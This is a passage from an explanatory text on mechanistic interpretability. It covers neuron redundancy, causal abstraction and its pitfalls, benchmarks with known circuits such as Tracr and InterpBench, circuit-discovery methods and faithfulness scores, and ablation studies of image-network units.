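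The opposite error can occur when the output is the smaller of the two neurons' activities. Removing either neuron then eliminates the output, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. In both cases, the effects of removing each neuron alone do not add up to the effect of removing both.

Redundancy also makes repairs harder. If the correct output was 0, both neurons are wrong, but correcting only one leaves the failure unchanged. An engineer who correctly fixed the first neuron would see no improvement and might well undo the fix.

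The neurons still have causal roles. Removing the first neuron has its full effect on an input where *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0, and removing both neurons reveals the redundancy on any input where both are active. Testing every combination is difficult because *n* neurons have 2ⁿ subsets.

A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, as Yavuz (2026) did in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with three small language models. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had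 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. The link with confidence is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, but redundancy clearly varies between questions.

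Researchers who attribute a function to one group of neurons are thus often assuming that no other group could perform it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks researchers to state such assumptions. For activation patching, they would have to say they assume that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. A separate complication, measured in removal experiments, is that networks can compensate for a removal while they run.

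### The same function with different neurons

A bank might use a network with two hidden neurons and no ReLU to compute the score 3 × income − 2 × debt. In one version, neuron 1 carries the income and neuron 2 the debt. In another, neuron 1 carries income plus debt, neuron 2 carries income minus debt, and the score is 0.5 times the first plus 2.5 times the second. Both versions give every applicant the same score, which is 10 for an applicant with income 4 and debt 1. But setting neuron 1 to zero changes that applicant's score to −2 in the first version and to 7.5 in the second.

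In any linear network, the activity of the hidden neurons can change without changing the output. Suppose the hidden activity is *h* = *Wx* and the output is *Vh*. For any invertible matrix *M*, replacing *W* with *MW* and *V* with *VM*⁻¹ may change every neuron's activity, but the output stays the same because the two changes cancel. This is a change of basis, and nothing in the network's behaviour makes one basis more correct than another.

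The triangle of features has this freedom too, because its ReLU comes only after the readout. Rotating all three directions by 120 degrees changes neither the angles between them nor any readout. But the third feature now lies along (1, 0), so zeroing neuron 1 erases the third feature instead of the first.

A ReLU on the hidden neurons removes nearly all of this freedom. Such a neuron's activity is zero until its weighted sum becomes positive, and then it rises. The weights that follow can rescale and add these activities, but they cannot move the bends where the activities start to rise. New neurons can therefore replace the old ones on every input only if each bends where an old neuron bends and rises on the same side, which means its weighted sum must be a positive multiple of the old neuron's. For example, merging two neurons by adding their weighted sums fails when those sums are 1 and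 −1, because their separate activities add up to 1 but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0.

The changes that remain are permutation, which reorders the neurons, and positive scaling, which might double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Neither affects which inputs activate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers have one, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron responds to, though it may respond to a mixture of features. They say the residual stream has no privileged basis, so asking about its 300th number is like asking about the bank's neuron 1 without knowing which version the bank uses.

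A change of basis can hide structure without destroying it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1), which is easy to read. After the coordinates are stretched and rotated, a reader can't interpret the individual numbers, but the pairs still form the same regular pattern, and a network can easily undo the transformation. The roles may then belong to directions or groups of neurons rather than to single neurons, and a researcher needs a way to test which ones.

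### Testing an algorithm against a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe such a test. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, and a mapping that translates states of the network into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the translation still holds when somebody interferes:

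translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention.

Their example is a puzzle with two pairs of objects. The network must decide whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. If each object is a 0 or a 1, four neurons can compare them:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

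Later layers output "yes" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ equals *h*₃ + *h*₄. The proposed algorithm has one variable for each pair, and the mapping sets the first variable to "same" when *h*₁ = *h*₂.

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction about the network's output. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The researcher then copies *h*₁ and *h*₂ into this run from a run on an input whose first pair is (0, 1). The algorithm predicts "yes", because both variables are now "different". The network also outputs "yes", because both sums are 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer.

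The two neurons together have a clear role that neither has alone. Copying only *h*₁ in this example changes nothing, because that neuron responds only when the first object is 1 and the second is 0. In networks that learn the task, roles match neurons less neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in one trained network no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but researchers found a match after rotating the hidden layer.

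### Many explanations for one network

Passing the test is less informative if more than one explanation can pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for this in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

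Different explanations of the same computation can place a fault in different parts of a network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is true, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Suppose a network wrongly outputs "true" when both inputs are true. Under the first description, the part that should detect "both" failed to activate. The second description has no such part, so the fault is in a part that activated when it should not have.

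Circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately, which can inflate the numbers. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so a network that has to use its neurons efficiently may be less ambiguous. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

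Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while holding the task fixed in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found structurally different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. That would make the ambiguity fairly harmless, because the different circuits would describe the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and its circuits were not interchangeable. The size of the parts also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP layers, were consistent across inputs but much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from input to input.

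### A mapping that can fit anything

The mapping in a causal abstraction can pick out individual neurons. It can also transform a layer's activity into new coordinates (in a simple case, by rotation), swap some of them between two runs, and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible transformation is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

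The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and every layer must have some activity that leads to each possible output. Under these assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can work roughly like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activity, computes what the algorithm would do, and finds some activity that makes the network give that answer. Because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm, the test reveals almost nothing about the network.

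Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough mapping, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models that still had random weights and could not do the task at all.

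However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the mapping's training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that the mapping they learn will work on new inputs.

### Choosing among explanations

The most direct remedy is to restrict the mapping. Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations, when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features as directions. In their experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings tracked the model's ability during training much more closely than the accuracy of non-linear mappings did, though it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the restriction is justified. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a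 linear test would miss. Geiger and colleagues accept that small networks do this, but know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects behaviour has been found to be encoded non-linearly.

They would rather judge an explanation by how well it predicts new cases. If a network really compares two pairs of objects, it should also succeed when the objects are arrows instead of faces, and the same part of the network should make the comparison. There is no reason to expect a mapping that works like a lookup table to pass this test. McCoy and colleagues give a good example of an explanation that generalises. They approximate a language model's activity with a fixed formula that combines each word with its grammatical position. By changing the position of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, they can make a model that read "the clever doctor helped the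 lawyer" behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when they had fitted it only to sentences with that word in other positions.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out as well as what it includes.

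Perhaps no single answer is needed. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but give identical predictions. Some variety is also unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that coarser descriptions of it can also be correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis, since the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays much the same. An engineer can accept several descriptions as long as they lead to the same repair, but the two accounts of XOR would lead to different ones.

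Engineers may also disagree about whether a part has gone wrong, as they might over the neuron labelled "vehicle close on the left". Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for comparing pairs, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same and so gives a wrong answer. A second algorithm, which includes this exception, fits the network perfectly. To say that the neurons for that pair misrepresent the objects, as seems natural, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that one might prefer it because it may predict new cases better, or because a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and push the network towards correcting it.

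## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

When two explanations fit a trained network equally well, there is no known design to check them against, as there is for a computer chip or a written program. Several groups have therefore studied systems that people designed or trained to work in a particular way. They applied methods for finding out what parts do and compared the results with the design.

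### One chip and three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from brain research on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run games for the Atari console, which used a nearly identical chip. A transistor is an electrical switch. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make an adder, and adders do part of the chip's arithmetic. Engineers know what each of these parts is for, so researchers can check the methods' results against the right answer.

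Jonas and Kording repeatedly started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, each time with a different transistor jammed in the "on" position. If a game failed to draw its first frame, they counted the transistor as necessary for that game.

| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

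(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to treat the 186 transistors in the second row as specific to particular games, such as Donkey Kong, though a researcher who knew nothing about chips might do so. Suppose that jamming a transistor spoils the carry when the chip adds two numbers. A game that needs a carry before its first frame fails to start, while a game that needs one only later starts normally. The transistor then seems specific to the first game, although it does the same job in both.

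The experiment correctly showed which games start without which transistors, but it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's function from those results. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks, where an intervention can establish that a component is causally relevant to a behaviour without identifying its causal role. Removing larger pieces helps only somewhat. Jonas and Kording expect that disabling the console's entire graphics chip would roughly separate functions, but they do not count knowing where something happens as understanding it.

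Their other analyses had similar results. When they compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, a few transistors showed a strong relationship, as neurons in the visual system do, but the five they present have no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. They also used a statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. The test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but for Pitfall it did not detect the influence in the other direction. Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both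 are real and important, but none of this describes how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording also mention a stricter test from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, which is that you understand a system when you can fix a broken one. To repair an adder, an engineer needs to know what it should output for each input, and the analyses did not show this.

One objection is that a chip differs from a brain because a small team designed it, it has only one type of transistor, and it behaves the same way every time. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for caution, but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. They also concede that starting a game is a poor test because it involves so many operations at once. Removing transistors could have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

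Trained networks also differ from the chip in that their weights hold both general machinery and whatever is specific to one behaviour. In the chip study, Donkey Kong and Pitfall differed because of the programs in their game cartridges, which the experiment did not alter. Looking for a part that serves a single behaviour is therefore more reasonable in a network than in a processor. The chip study is still a good reason not to infer that a part has such a role solely from the effect of removing it.

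### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a way to get a neural network with a known design. Tracr is a compiler: it takes a short program and produces the weights of a transformer that carries it out, without any training. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. One example calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

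```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token as 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not. An MLP layer can do this because each mark depends on only one token. The second line selects the current position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over those positions. One attention head carries out both lines. For the text "x a c x", the MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into one dimension of the residual stream, and the head writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into another.

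To build the network, Tracr first computes which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed components, and arranges these in layers so that each component comes after the ones it depends on. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream.

An engineer can debug a compiled network of this kind part by part, almost as easily as the sorting program. If the output at the second position were 1 instead of 1/2, the engineer could check the mark for "a" in the stream. If the mark were 1, the fault would be in the MLP layer, and if it were 0, the fault would be in the attention head.

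But compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by learning a compressed version of the stream while keeping the layers' weights fixed. For the counting program, they reduced the stream from 14 numbers to 6 without harming performance.

Compression was less faithful for a program that sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one and moving it to the corresponding position. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original compiled network. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed around 0.8. Even this limited form of training made the compiler's labels inexact. The compiled network had stored each target position as a choice among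 separate slots, but the compressed one seemed to store it as a single quantity.

### Searching for the known parts

Automated circuit discovery tries to find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced one of the main methods, called ACDC. It starts with all the connections in the network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a different input that does not call for the behaviour. It then measures how far the output has moved from the intact network's, using the KL divergence *D*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ that is zero when they are identical. ACDC removes the connection permanently if

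*D* without the connection − *D* with the connection < τ,

where τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

If the true circuit is known, researchers can check a method's result against it. The true positive rate is the share of the circuit's connections that the method found, and the false positive rate is the share of all other connections that it wrongly included. Plotting the first rate against the second for many thresholds gives a curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that perfectly separates the circuit's connections from the rest, and about 0.5 for random guessing.

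Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks, one that calculates a running fraction and one that reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced signals with those from other inputs. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. A researcher who didn't already know the correct circuit would have had two different circuits for the same network and no obvious reason to trust the one found using zeros.

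The other tests used circuits that researchers had found by hand in small language models. In one, GPT-2 small (released in 2019) reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had identified all 68. The agreement is impressive, but the earlier researchers could have been wrong, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include some unnecessary connections and leave out important ones.

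### Training a network to have a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with both a reliable answer key and realistic weights. They took compiled transformers and trained new ones to work the same way inside. For each part of the compiled network, they chose a matching attention head or MLP layer in the new network, which also had spare heads with no counterpart. The training loss has three terms:

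1. If one copies the activity of matching parts from another input in both networks, the outputs should agree.
2. If one copies the activity of a spare part from another input, the output should stay correct for the original input.
3. Without any interference, the output should be correct.

The second term is new, and Gupta and colleagues use the function 3*x* + 2 to show why it is needed. Suppose a network's output is the sum of one matching part, *h*₁ = 3*x* + 2, and two spare parts, *h*₂ = *x* and *h*₃ = −*x*. The spare parts cancel, so the output is correct, and copying *h*₁ from another input also gives what the design predicts. The network would therefore satisfy the first and third terms. But parts outside the supposed circuit still affect its output. If *x* is 1, copying *h*₂ alone from a run where *x* is 5 changes the output from 5 to 9. This kind of problem occurred when Gupta and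 colleagues trained without the second term.

InterpBench contains 86 such networks, and the main comparison used 16 of them. ACDC did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. If one picks a score at random from each method, ACDC's is higher about 74% of the time. Earlier tests, mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. On one network, however, all but one of the other methods beat ACDC.

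Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient, performed poorly. The gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because training had continued until the networks passed every test. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two signals. This would correct the attribution of zero in the earlier example, where the output stops rising once *h* reaches 1. The average gradient as *h* goes from 0 to 3 is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the true effect of 1. EAP-IG's performance on InterpBench was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

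Even when a network's circuit is known, whether a test confirms it depends on how the test replaces the activity of other parts. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activity of parts outside the circuit with activity from other inputs or with averages, the output hardly ever changed. But in one network, setting the typical part outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of outputs, while using another input's activity changed none. Gupta and colleagues think this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, but it also fits the common view that zeroing is unreliable. Zeroing had given ACDC perfect results on Tracr's networks, so a replacement method that works on one kind of known system can mislead on another.

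Locating a component is also easier than identifying its function. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the correct circuits from 84 InterpBench networks and asked what each of the 163 components does. The agents could run their own experiments, including ablation and activation patching. The best agent chose the right category from five for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Describing the functions in writing was harder, and the highest average score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models' initial guesses were usually sensible, and more of their failures came from incomplete tests or code that did not run.

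### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

The true circuits in most language models are unknown, so researchers judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which usually means how well it preserves the model's output when they replace everything outside it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes. By that standard, the best methods either score components by attribution or learn which ones to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also worked well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

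These comparisons assume that a circuit with a higher score is a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested that assumption by comparing circuits of the same size, using two measures:

faithfulness score = −(average KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's);

held-out behaviour score = share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model.

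For the task with years, the second score instead counts answers later than the starting year. Geng and colleagues call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower behaviour score has the higher faithfulness score.

They first made circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones, so that no search method was involved. Misranking occurred in all 14 tasks, ten of them from InterpBench. When the replacements were signals from other prompts, misranking was fairly rare in comparisons that included the known circuit. It could be much more common when the replacements were zeros. In one InterpBench network, the known circuit ranked below an altered one in 72% of comparisons, and in those cases the altered circuit's behaviour score was 61 percentage points lower on average.

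Next, they compared circuits from four discovery methods. The table shows the results when the replacement signals came from other prompts. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects connections. The loss is the average difference in behaviour score within the misranked pairs.

| Method | Misranked, language models | Loss (points) | Misranked, InterpBench | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
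| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

For the four tasks in ordinary language models, the score favoured the worse of two circuits in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but an engineer who chose the worse one would usually lose little. EAP-IG had the highest rate of such errors on these tasks, perhaps partly because many of its circuits were nearly equally good. On the task with years, their average behaviour score was 99.7%.

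Some disagreement is also inevitable because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the intact model gives two possible answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, while another gives 90% and 10%. The first circuit has a KL divergence from the model of only 0.0008 but picks the other answer, while the second has a divergence of 0.49 and picks the same answer as the model. Ranking the first circuit as more faithful counts as a misranking, though it could reasonably be called the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change can flip the answer when two answers are almost equally likely. They also tried two other versions of the faithfulness score and found similar problems.

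### What replacing the other signals does

Geng and colleagues offer a further explanation, which they call context distortion. A circuit's parts normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals changes the parts' outputs. Suppose a part in the circuit computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), where *a* comes from inside the circuit and *b* from outside. In the intact network, *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, so the result is 1. If *b* instead comes from another prompt, where it is 5, the result is 0. If a researcher sets *b* to zero, the result is 3. The part computes the same function in all three cases. A faithfulness score therefore partly measures how well a circuit works when outside signals are replaced, and a different circuit may score higher without being closer to what the intact network does.

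Biologists have met a similar problem in zebra finches. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, although birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its immediate effect overstates the region's own contribution.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues picked 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a percentage point and the misranking held on two separate sets of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the original signals outside them. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

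This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. It is weaker evidence that restoring signals generally makes rankings more accurate, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per case and the researchers had selected cases where the ranking was wrong. We would also need to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking. Restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute alone, so Geng and colleagues treat the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a new way to score circuits.

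Their behaviour score has the same weakness to some extent. To find out what answer a circuit gives, they also have to set the signals outside it to something, and they always use signals from other prompts. "Behaviourally worse" therefore means worse under that replacement. One published circuit, for completing the documentation of Python functions, agreed with its model on only 34% of new prompts by this measure, and several discovery methods found circuits that did better. Geng and colleagues also point out that a circuit can give the right answers by the wrong mechanism.

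### From small known systems to large trained ones

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that methods which cannot find accurate circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. Their argument is a reasonable default, but EAP may be an exception. If it performed poorly because the way the networks were trained made their gradients unusually small, it might do better on an ordinary model.

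Success on InterpBench is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on language models than failure is. Each InterpBench network runs one small algorithm and has too few features to show much superposition, whereas a language model does thousands of things with the same weights. The training also removes backups, because if a spare part could take over from a part of the circuit, copying activity into that part of the circuit would not have the effect the design requires. Methods that pass on InterpBench have therefore not been tested on the redundancy that Yavuz found in ordinary language models, where two separate groups of neurons could often each do the same job alone.

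There is some evidence that success can extend to ordinary language models. Khan and colleagues tried their agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and the best agent described 8 of 10 components correctly. The answer key was again another group's analysis, so the result shows agreement between two investigations of the model rather than with a known design.

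These tests also don't show whether a method can find faults. They check whether it finds the parts that do a job, but the networks do their jobs almost perfectly, so they have no faults to find. Tracr would make it fairly easy to test fault-finding directly. Someone could introduce an error into one line of a program, compile it, and see whether a method picks out the part of the network that the changed line produced. A method that failed this test would be a poor choice for finding faults in a language model, where no one has an original program to compare.

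## What happens when neurons, heads and layers are removed

To find out what a part of an ordinary trained network does, researchers usually observe which inputs make it active, then remove it and see what changes. Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that such experiments might support:

1. Information is present: somebody could work out a property of the input from the part's activity.
2. The part matters: changing it changes the network's behaviour.
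3. The part performs a stated operation: it turns inputs into outputs in the way a description predicts.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. For example, language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, so information may be present even if nothing later depends on it. To support a claim about the operation a part performs, Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions from the description of that operation, such as which later quantities should change when the part is disturbed and which should stay much the same. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies find a neuron with a causal effect but do not specify what operation it performs.

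### Matching neurons to regions of a picture

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used network dissection to label the neurons of VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. Each set is called a unit, and it outputs a map of how active it is at each position. The last convolutional layer has 512 units.

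To label a unit, the researchers first find the level that its activity exceeds at only 1% of all positions in a large collection of pictures. The positions above that level are the unit's active region. A separate image model marks where each of 1,825 visual concepts, such as snow or wheels, appears in the same pictures. The match between a unit and a concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

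IoU = area where the unit is active and the concept is present ÷ area where at least one of these is true.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, snow covers 60, and 40 are in both regions. The two regions together cover 120 pixels, so the IoU is 40/120, or 1/3. The unit is labeled with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that IoU is at least 4%.

Units in the last layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training labels named only scenes. One unit responded to aeroplanes, with an IoU of 9%. Even a good detector can have a low IoU, because the active region always covers 1% of the total area. If aeroplanes covered only a tenth of that, a perfect detector would score no more than 10%. Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled pictures. Its peak activity alone distinguished aeroplanes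 from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that the unit contains information about aeroplanes. The label could still be slightly wrong, since the method can only choose from its list of concepts. For example, it might well give the label "aeroplane" to a unit that responded to any shiny metal against the sky.

### Removing units from an image classifier

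To test whether the units matter, Bau and colleagues set them to zero without retraining the network. For each type of scene, they used training pictures to rank the 512 units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. The four most important units for ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. They then used new pictures to measure the effect of removing groups of units. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

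| Units removed from the last layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. Removing only the four most important units reduced the accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. The results were similar for other types of scene. On average, removing the 20 units most important for a type of scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

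So a few units supply most of what the last layer contributes to recognising a ski resort, but they also help to recognise other scenes. Each of the 365 scenes has a list of its top 20 units, and the layer has only 512 units, so a unit is on about 14 lists on average. Removing 20 units can leave accuracy over all scenes largely intact because most other scenes lose only one or two of their own top 20. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest labels tended to be important for many scenes.

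They also removed units from networks that generate pictures, where the effects are easier to see. In a network that draws churches, removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units could turn a window into a door but did not put a door in the sky. These results give some support to the claim that the units perform a stated operation, since the label "tree" predicts what should disappear and what should stay. But the labels do not account for everything, because in a network that draws kitchens, the window unit was inactive in some pictures that had windows.

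### Selective neurons and important neurons

Two years before that study, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had come to a conclusion that seems to contradict it. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of picture:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and *b* its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

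In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) then removed units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by how much the network's loss on test pictures increased. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units were if anything less important. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others.

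The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this by removing a unit that responds to beds from another network, which classifies 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Every class has the same number of test pictures, so a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by just 23/365, or 0.06 points.

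Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With so many units and classes to compare, some large drops will occur by chance, but a drop of 23 points means that the network got 46 more of the 200 test pictures of youth hostels wrong, which is too many to be chance.

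Selectivity for a class is also different from selectivity for a feature. A neuron that detects snow well would respond to glaciers and ski slopes as well as ski resorts, so it would be only moderately selective for any one of these classes. Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity for features, and they say it is unclear whether their results would apply to it.

For debugging, accuracy on one class is usually more useful than overall accuracy, because failures tend to involve particular kinds of input. If a network stops recognising bedrooms, a sensible place to look is a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on bedrooms, such as one that detects beds. But that unit may respond correctly to every bed, and the mistake may come from a later layer that gives its output too little weight.

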